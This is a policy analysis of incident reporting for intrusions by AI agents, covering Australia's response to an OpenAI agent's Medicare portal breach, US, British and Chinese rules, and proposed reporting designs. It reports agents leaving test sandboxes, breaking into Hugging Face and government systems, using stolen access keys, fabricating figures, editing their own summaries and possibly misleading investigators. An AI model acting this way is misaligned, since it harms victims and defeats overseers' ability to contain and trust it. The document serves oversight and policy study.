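In June, before the attack, OpenAI argued for federal rules in *A blueprint for a federal framework*. It said the federal government is well placed to oversee frontier models because it has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and experts on cyberattacks and weapons. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the blueprint appeared the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI evidently wanted to influence a law while members of Congress were still drafting it.

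The argument is strongest for tests that need secret information. It applies less obviously to incident reports, because a state office can receive an account of a break-in without knowing any secrets. However, federal officials might recognise that foreign spies were also exploiting the flaw an agent used, and could then warn other victims across the country.

In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Altman and Greg Brockman later proposed mandatory safeguards that would impose a stronger duty than the accord does, but their proposal mainly concerns what a company must prove in advance. A future victim in Hugging Face's position might still not learn whose agents were in its systems. OpenAI also has an interest in replacing several state regulators with one federal one, so the wording on preemption deserves close attention, though that interest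 doesn't make OpenAI's case wrong.

Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, considers the current voluntary arrangements too weak. It has called for mandatory incident reporting, government power to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and liability rules. Liability could encourage companies to prevent attacks as well as report them, but it might also make their lawyers more cautious about what the companies admit in reports.

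Others worry about slowing American developers. Clayton wants candid reporting without "holding people back", and Moran's bill would require Commerce to consult developers to avoid unnecessary burdens. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, supports both of Moran's bills and argues that the reporting bill gives the government information without dictating how companies innovate. He is probably right about reporting, because a company already investigating a serious incident can describe it with little extra work. The worry is more justified for emergency shutdowns, which could cost a company and its customers a great deal if officials misjudge the danger.

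### What the November election changes

Democrats won control of both chambers in November. According to Lau and colleagues, they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In January, Lieu will become caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House, which should help his bills get attention.

Democrats will still need Republican support to pass the bills. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four more. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. On these figures, Democrats would be 31 short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. A veto is far from certain, given Clayton's interest in mandatory reporting, but the White House will strongly influence the final text.

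Oversight may change sooner than the law, because committees under Democratic control will be able to subpoena documents. Democrats and outside groups have put AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents on the oversight agenda. In October, Representative Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined to rule out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders oppose such a panel because it would take work away from them.

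A new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, co-chaired by Moran and two other members, also plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. It will draw on members' contacts in companies and intelligence agencies, which could help it learn about an incident quickly. But it would need a committee's powers to compel a company to hand anything over.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could still pass the Kill Switch Act, but the bill remained in committee late that month. Even if it became law on 31 December, companies might not have to report until the end of March, because Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rule that the reporting duty depends on.

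The annual defence bill is a more likely route for AI legislation before January. House leaders of both parties support using it to tighten controls on chip exports, and lawmakers have circulated possible wording. Tighter export controls would not require anyone to report an attack by an AI agent. S. 5601 would fit naturally into a defence bill because the Senate Armed Services Committee handles both, but there is no clear sign it will be included this year. A general reporting duty will most likely have to wait for the new Congress, where Trahan's revised bill could be one starting point.

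## What are Australia, Britain and China doing?

In November 2026, Australia's government promised a law that would make frontier developers report incidents quickly, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website and OpenAI took almost three months to tell anyone in Australia. The US Congress is still debating a similar requirement. Britain has one of the strongest public testing bodies but places few legal duties on developers. China has very short reporting deadlines, though they mostly apply to the victims of an attack.

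### How the news reached Canberra

On 19 June, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

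OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's digital intelligence agency. They took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

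The news took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, and the government took nine more to pass the news on. A 72-hour reporting deadline that started at discovery would have saved almost four weeks here, though it would not have helped in most of the summer's other cases.

The last nine days suggest that governments also need a proper place to receive these reports. Services Australia rated the breach's impact "low", and a briefing for the minister said it had no regulatory implications. When the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, the agency's security chief said it had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the flaw. That is a sensible response to a software flaw, but it left out the people best placed to ask why the agent had attacked.

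Officials also worried about publicity. OpenAI had said it would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to discuss Medicare publicly without mutual consent. Requiring developers to report incidents to the government would not, on its own, ensure that the public found out.

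Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in late September. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister responsible for technology, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not. The government set up a task force to look for gaps in the law.

### What OpenAI admitted and promised

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned to tell people sooner, "even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

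By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five Australian federal and state government websites. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents. The company was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review its old records for such incidents, and its own models did much of the reading. A smaller developer might not be able to afford a search on that scale.

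Kwon promised immediate notice to affected parties, regular updates and more monitoring during training. OpenAI would also review its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Some early evidence suggests that the company had become faster at giving notice. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that, the week before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

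OpenAI's internal communication had also failed. Sam Altman met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, in early September and did not mention Medicare. Kwon said Altman hadn't known about the breach, although OpenAI's security team had recorded it weeks earlier. A promise to notify people immediately depends on news of a breach reaching someone with the authority to act on it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. Anthropic said it had found no breaches of Australian government systems. Both companies had agreed to be the main buyers of computing power from large data centres in Australia that were still awaiting approval, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. This gave them reason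 to be agreeable, and their support may weaken once they see a draft with penalties.

### The law Australia plans

The Albanese government announced its plans on 10 November. A new regulator would enforce six duties for companies that want to offer frontier AI in Australia, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government of incidents "rapidly", publish safety frameworks and adapt to updated standards. The government has not yet defined a frontier company or an incident, or said how quickly companies would have to report incidents or how large the penalties would be.

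On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare breach. One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and "agentic cyber incidents", with deadlines. If the final law follows that wording, it should cover the Medicare breach, which fell far below the American state laws' thresholds. Albanese called the breach's direct consequences minor but still considered the breach serious.

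The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it developed a model that behaved harmfully and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone intended the intrusion, but they would have to show what reasonable steps were and that the company had not taken them. Courts already decide such questions in other fields.

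Nobody has tested whether Australia's current criminal law could apply to OpenAI. Officials privately thought the company was unlikely to have broken the law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had not received a formal report of a crime or opened an investigation. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law.

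A joint parliamentary committee had already sent Albanese early advice on 12 October, recommending outside audits with access to companies' systems and clear deadlines for incident reports (UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*). Its final report makes 46 recommendations, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee wants evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access". Companies that train models abroad, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Britain's AISI would be an obvious candidate to evaluate them, so its evaluations could gain legal weight in Australia before they have any in Britain.

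The committee also wants to extend "limited-use protections". If a company was required to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not use that information to penalise it, but they could still investigate independently. Companies would have less reason to let their lawyers remove anything useful from a report. But the developer may hold nearly all the evidence. Kwon himself said Australia might not have known about the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email, and an independent investigation would probably have to begin with the same transcripts. The law would need to say whether a regulator could demand those transcripts separately and use them.

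None of this is law yet. The government aimed to introduce its bill by the end of 2026, but by November it planned only to publish further details that year and introduce the bill in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked where the government would find people capable of testing the models. The plan also relies on companies wanting to do business in Australia, so it would give the government little power over a foreign developer that only puts an open-weight model online.

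### Britain's tests and its missing duties

Britain is further ahead on testing, but AISI examines models by agreement with their developers. Developers decide which unreleased models to offer and when, and AISI has no power to make them report what an agent did in their own tests. The government's September 2026 update on AI listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

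A reasonable argument for the voluntary approach is that developers might be less willing to give AISI early access to their models if it could fine them. But a government can keep the testers separate from the enforcers, as Australia proposes to do, and a legal duty to report incidents need not change how AISI arranges its tests.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would do little to fill the gap. It would update Britain's rules for essential services such as energy and health, and extend them to large data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Regulated companies would have to give initial notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. These duties will not apply until Parliament passes the bill and ministers bring them into force.

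As introduced, the bill covers incidents that affect a regulated company's own systems and services. If an agent attacked a British hospital, the hospital might have to report it, but the developer would not have to do so just because its agent was responsible. A developer that also ran a regulated data centre or cloud service would have duties if the agent disrupted that service. The bill would let ministers extend the rules to more kinds of organisation later, possibly including AI developers, but the rules would still need a new reporting requirement for attacks on other organisations.

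If an agent broke into a British health statistics site and copied tables containing no personal data, data protection law would not require a report. Britain would therefore probably depend on an email from the developer to learn of the break-in, as Australia did.

### China's deadlines

China already has some of the shortest reporting deadlines in the world. National measures in force since 1 November 2025 apply to "network operators", a term broad enough to include AI companies that provide services over a network. The deadlines apply to incidents that officials class as "relatively major" or worse, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information or a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

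An operator of critical infrastructure must report such an incident within one hour. Central government bodies and the organisations they manage have two hours, and other operators have four. The operator must also produce a fuller report on the incident's causes, the harm and the lessons learned within 30 days of dealing with it.

A Chinese company would have to report a sufficiently damaging attack whether it came from a person or an agent. It is less clear whether the agent's developer would have to report it too. The measures define an incident as harm to networks, information systems or their data, from causes that include human actions and software defects, and they don't expressly say whose network it must be. But the duty arises when an operator has an incident, which most naturally means one on its own network. A regulator might stretch that to include a developer whose agent attacked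 an outsider. The Medicare breach would probably fall below the reporting threshold anyway.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI are more useful in cases of misuse. A provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities must act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities. A Chinese company that caught a campaign like GTG-1002 on its service would therefore have to tell the government, whereas Anthropic did so voluntarily. The rules don't specify how many hours a provider has to report. They also exempt organisations that develop a model but don't offer it to the public in China, so they probably wouldn't cover an unreleased model that escaped during a test.

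### When an attack crosses a border

On 25 September, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Reuters reported that China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American account presents the new term as agreed, while Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it. The two sides were due to hold their next exchange by November. It isn't clear whether they did, or which incidents they would raise through the channel and how quickly.

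Such a channel could be most useful in the first hours of an attack. Suppose agents running on an American model break into a Chinese power company from rented servers in a third country. Chinese officials may not know whether the attack came from American spies, criminals or agents that had escaped from a test. They could send American officials the attackers' internet addresses and the times of the intrusion, and ask whether any American developer recognised the activity. If one did, it could shut the agents down and report what they had taken, and China would have less reason to retaliate against the American government for an attack it had not ordered.

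American officials can only pass on what they know, though. A developer might not yet have traced the attack to its own agents, as happened with Hugging Face, or might have chosen not to report it. Chinese officials might learn of an attack within hours because of China's reporting deadlines, while the American officials at the other end of the channel have heard nothing. An incident channel therefore needs domestic reporting rules and a list of people to call at each developer.

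The channel would also do little about deliberate espionage. China denied involvement in GTG-1002 and would presumably deny the next campaign too. A government caught spying could also claim that an agent had acted on its own. Transcripts might disprove this, but few governments would hand a rival the full records of one of their most capable models. With an open-weight model, the developer may have no records to check.

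US allies have focused on advising defenders. Around the time the US government cut foreign users off from Anthropic's strongest models, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a joint "call to action". The agencies told organisations to use AI in their defences, retire outdated systems, tighten access controls and test their incident response plans, according to Information Age's *Call to action*. They also warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months.

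In October, the Australian Signals Directorate's annual threat report said that new threats had emerged "from the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing", according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. In September, one of the United States' closest allies had learned through an email to a public inbox of a break-in by an American company's agent. The Five Eyes already share secret intelligence, so they could probably agree on a shared contact point for developers more easily than the United States and China could.

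## What should a reporting regime for AI-run intrusions contain?

Australia has promised a reporting law but has not yet defined an incident, and California may soon rewrite its existing law. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order emergency shutdowns, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that these are only proposals to a legislature that returns on 7 December. Whoever drafts the next law will have to decide which events developers must report and how quickly, who reads the reports, and what happens afterwards.

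Experts agree on some of what a reporting regime should contain. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, makes seven recommendations, most of them in response to that summer's break-ins. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, want broader reporting at a lower cost to companies. Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a stricter system for a narrower set of dangers.

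The right design depends partly on what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists several uses, including preventing repeat incidents, spotting new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. These uses mostly require detail, but reports meant to help stop an attack in progress have to arrive quickly.

### Which events should count?

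A law that covers only serious harm is easy to apply, but officials would almost certainly learn that an AI system had killed 50 people even without a required report. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and GovAI would add near misses.

Arnold and Llerena would also base reporting on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about risk. Such an event might be unexpected, reveal advanced ability in a field such as hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. This criterion would cover a worrying test result even if it harmed nobody.

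But OpenAI's behaviour over a German website shows how a company could exploit such a rule. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a software developers' site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI knew its agents had used the site. It said it had kept quiet because this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. If companies must report only new information, they can make the same excuse every time. So a regulator should decide when a kind of event has become too familiar to report.

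Ortega would have developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model, arguing that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would be an incident. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a programmer with no security training find and exploit flaws in realistic conditions. If a customer with no such training uses the model to do that, the developer would have to report it, whether or not the customer attacks anybody. This makes developers think about incidents in advance, but it also lets them decide what counts as one. A vague claim is hard to weaken, so someone else would need to review the case before release.

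A factual trigger would probably work best for intrusions. The developer would report any case in which an agent entered a system, account or network without permission. Nobody would first have to establish whether the agent was deceptive or whether catastrophic risk had increased. The broader triggers could supplement this one, and a regulator could adjust them by rule, as Arnold and Llerena suggest.

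Requiring a separate report for every unsanctioned action could overwhelm officials. AISI's testers recorded such actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, a developer that carried out 100,000 runs would have about 8,200 to report, most of them presumably minor. To reduce the volume, the developer would report individually only events that affected an outsider or defeated its containment, and send a quarterly count of the rest, with a few examples of each type. The regulator would lose detail and have to trust the developer's sorting, so it should be able to demand the records behind any figure. Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie report on California, count the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

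### Tests, internal use and ordinary agents

The Hugging Face attack began in a test, and most of the agents used a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. GovAI would therefore have the reporting regime cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena agree, and expect the gap between developers' public and internal models to grow as they use AI to speed up their own research.

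Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released systems, though he says developers could in principle write national security cases for systems used internally too. This limit keeps the burden low, but it would have excluded OpenAI's research model. Evaluations designed to provoke bad behaviour will sometimes succeed, though, and a duty to report every success would discourage thorough testing. A law could therefore exempt behaviour that the test was meant to provoke, provided it stayed inside the sandbox.

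Matias and Zhang object to a different limit, arguing that laws that define frontier models by training cost or computing power miss most of the agents people use. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools. About half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could, for example, browse the web or control a computer. Meta's Muse agent system quickly passed four million users after its September release. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates.

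A modest model with a company's passwords can do more damage than a highly capable one without them. But a small firm whose AI purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's website cannot analyse how the model was trained. The firm could file a one-page notice and send its logs to the model's developer, who would have to file the fuller report if the model itself seemed to be at fault. Nobody would have to file that report for an open-weight model whose developer is abroad or unknown, so the regulator would have to rely on the logs.

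Public records are a poor substitute for such notices. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents, so the database must be missing many incidents, even if it counts them differently.

### How fast, and to whom?

Ortega wants incidents reported immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. Arnold and Llerena would reserve rapid reporting for the most severe cases and think events like the Hugging Face breach may be reported more slowly. The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis.

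Staged reports settle much of this disagreement. Arnold and Llerena themselves suggest a simple notice where quick reporting would interfere with containing the incident, followed by a full account. Europe's NIS2 directive already requires a similar sequence from companies that have been attacked. A short notice within 24 hours seems worth requiring even in a case like Hugging Face, because the agents had collected credentials and used several outside services, and other victims might not have known they were affected.

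Early reports are less accurate. Hugging Face first described the attack as the work of one agent, and OpenAI first called its research model "pre-release". Fining companies for honest mistakes in a first notice would encourage them to delay reporting, so the law should require prompt corrections instead. The deadline should also start when the event is discovered, not when the company decides that it qualifies for reporting.

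The affected organisation should receive the report first, because it can immediately change its passwords. For reports to government, Arnold and Llerena favour a large federal role because states often lack the expertise and authority to handle national security. They also want officials to share what they learn. California can already pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor and the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains, but some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' internal risk assessments. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that sign suitable agreements.

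A company could file one report for several governments. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of a separate state report, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Reporting only to the federal government would save companies time, but states would depend on federal officials to share the reports.

Whoever receives the reports needs staff who can act on them. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a reporting mandate does not replace the ability to respond, and Australia's handling of OpenAI's email about Medicare supports this.

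### What should investigators get?

Arnold and Llerena list the questions a useful report would answer. Some concern how alarming the event was: how strong the sandbox was, what instructions and incentives the model had, how its safeguards differed from those on public models, and how hard it was to stop. Others concern the company's conduct, such as how it detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it told the people affected. The rest concern what comes next, including whether any harm is continuing and on what conditions the company will restart testing.

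Answering these questions takes evidence, and GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must keep. In late July, Anthropic could find its April break-in only because it still had the transcripts. A developer that deletes logs after 30 days might never find such a case. Keeping records for a long time costs money and can expose customers' data, so a law might require full records of tests but only selected records of ordinary use.

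The records should include network traffic and commands as well as the model's own account. Matias and Zhang argue that models trained by reinforcement learning have incentives to mislead investigators and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise this. GovAI also asks for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator.

GovAI would require independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough, which EU law does not require. The developer would have to plan repairs, someone would check that it made them, and the lessons would go to the whole industry. Ortega would give more power to a government agency, which could question the model extensively, examine some of the model's internal workings, and then require every relevant developer to adopt the fixes the agency chose. This would spread lessons faster than GovAI's approach, including mistaken ones.

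Ortega bases his proposal on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. This separation lets investigators say that a bad rule contributed to a crash without criticizing their own agency. An AI regime that gave both jobs to one agency would lose this advantage.

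### OpenAI's voluntary scheme

A company can also adopt a reporting system without waiting for a law. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, along with six reports of concerning behaviour. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag an incident. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. The target is six business days for straightforward cases and 12 for minor investigations, but complex cases have no timetable. Each published report covers what happened, any harm and how the company found out. OpenAI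 may publish before it has fixed the problem.

The threshold is much lower than in the American state laws. In one of the first six cases, a user asked a model for earnings figures, and the model searched for exposed access keys and used them without authorisation. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. Another report covered 27 instances in which a model had edited the summaries it used to continue its work. Other developers can use reports at this level to learn what to look for long before anyone is hurt.

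The scheme is weakest for the most serious incidents, because its track for large investigations has no deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone into that track, according to Varghese in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. OpenAI also decides what to publish, and warns that the reports do not show how often its models misbehave. A law could keep the scheme's low threshold and require companies to notify officials immediately when they open a large investigation. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

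### Why would a company report itself?

A candid report can be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over its incidents, and Wiblin said in December that he was suing the company over the Hugging Face attack. Lawyers for OpenAI's competitors might well respond by advising their clients to write as little as possible.

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets set conditions. GovAI recommends pilot schemes to encourage early, candid reports, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. However, some companies would escape penalties they deserved, and victims could find it harder to recover their losses. A narrow version could follow the limited-use protections proposed in Australia, while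 letting victims sue and regulators act on the underlying logs. A company that hid an incident or failed to warn its victim would lose the protection.

Aviation offers some evidence that people will report their mistakes when it is safe to do so. American pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year, but that doesn't show how many crashes the reports prevented. Developers also have more to fear than pilots, including lawsuits and lost customers.

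In aviation, voluntary reports from pilots supplement mandatory accident investigations, and the same combination would suit AI. Dixon and Frase (2024) drew on reporting systems in other fields to argue for a mixed system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Under such a system, developers would have to report serious intrusions, while employees, customers and researchers could choose to report what they had seen.

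Safe harbours are less effective when a company never looks for incidents. Arnold and Llerena therefore recommend minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot reduce what it has to report by assessing less. For intrusions, one such requirement could be an automatic search of every test transcript and network log for unexpected outside connections. This would be much cheaper than OpenAI's review of its old records, but it would find only the kinds of incident it was designed to detect.

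Arnold and Llerena would also let companies anonymise and combine reports, so that the company that reports most diligently does not look like the worst. But customers would then not know which developer had the problem. The anonymity might not last anyway, because there are so few frontier developers. For example, if an anonymous report had said that AI agents attacked a platform that hosts AI models, readers would have guessed whose agents they were.

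IAPS also proposes that companies joining a voluntary framework pay a deposit, which they would get back in stages for taking part in good faith. The deposit would have to be large to matter to a company with $20 billion in revenue, and somebody would have to judge whether companies were acting in good faith.

### What should the public see?

An incident report may describe an unfixed flaw, and a government database of such reports would attract hackers. The first notice should therefore leave out exploit code and working credentials. Officials can privately warn other organisations that use the same software and delay publishing the technical details until a fix is available.

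Delaying the public report gives up some public scrutiny during the weeks when people most want answers. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts, including employees of competing companies, with much of the useful early analysis of the Hugging Face breach, which was possible only because both companies had published something. A fixed date for a public version, perhaps 90 days after the first notice, would keep the delay from becoming permanent. The company could ask for more time before publishing details of a particular flaw, but not for the whole report.

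### A model report on the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July 2026. The table shows what it might have filed under a regime with deadlines of 24 hours, seven days and 45 days. The deadlines are illustrative and do not come from any of the proposals.

| | First notice | Update | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due | 21 July | 27 July | 3 September |
| Event | Agents in a cyber evaluation left their sandbox and entered Hugging Face's systems; number of agents unknown | How they reached the internet, how they communicated and which systems they entered | Full timeline from the first misuse of a package server in May, including about 700 attacking agents |
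| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with cyber classifiers off | Instructions, time limits and remaining safeguards | How many agents of each model OpenAI started, and how many attacked |
| Affected parties | Hugging Face, contacted 20 July; others possible | Modal's customer and the four outside accounts found so far, with the time of each warning | Confirmed losses and any stolen data or credentials still at risk |
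| Containment | Whether any agents are still running; confirmation that OpenAI has preserved the logs and models | Which similar runs OpenAI has paused | Repairs, tests of those repairs and conditions for restarting |
| Cause | Unknown | Flaws in the package server; warnings in June and early July | Role of the impossible exercises, monitoring and training, with independent investigators' findings |

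The final deadline looks achievable, since OpenAI and the outside researchers both published detailed accounts in late August. But those accounts don't include the number of agents of each model that OpenAI started or an outside check on whether training had encouraged the attack, both of which are required in the last column. Investigating the training might take longer, so the regulator could accept the rest of the report on time and set a later date for that part.

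An earlier notice might have mattered more. Moran's bill might have required one by 11 July, a week after OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the package server. With the factual trigger and a 24-hour deadline, the notice would have been due on 5 July, two days before OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. OpenAI could have reported in a sentence or two that agents under test had gained administrator access to an internal server without permission, had used it to exchange messages, and might have reached the internet. An official could then have asked OpenAI why it thought restarting was safe.

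That might not have prevented the attack, since the agents then used flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. The official would also have had to read the notice on the Sunday of a holiday weekend.
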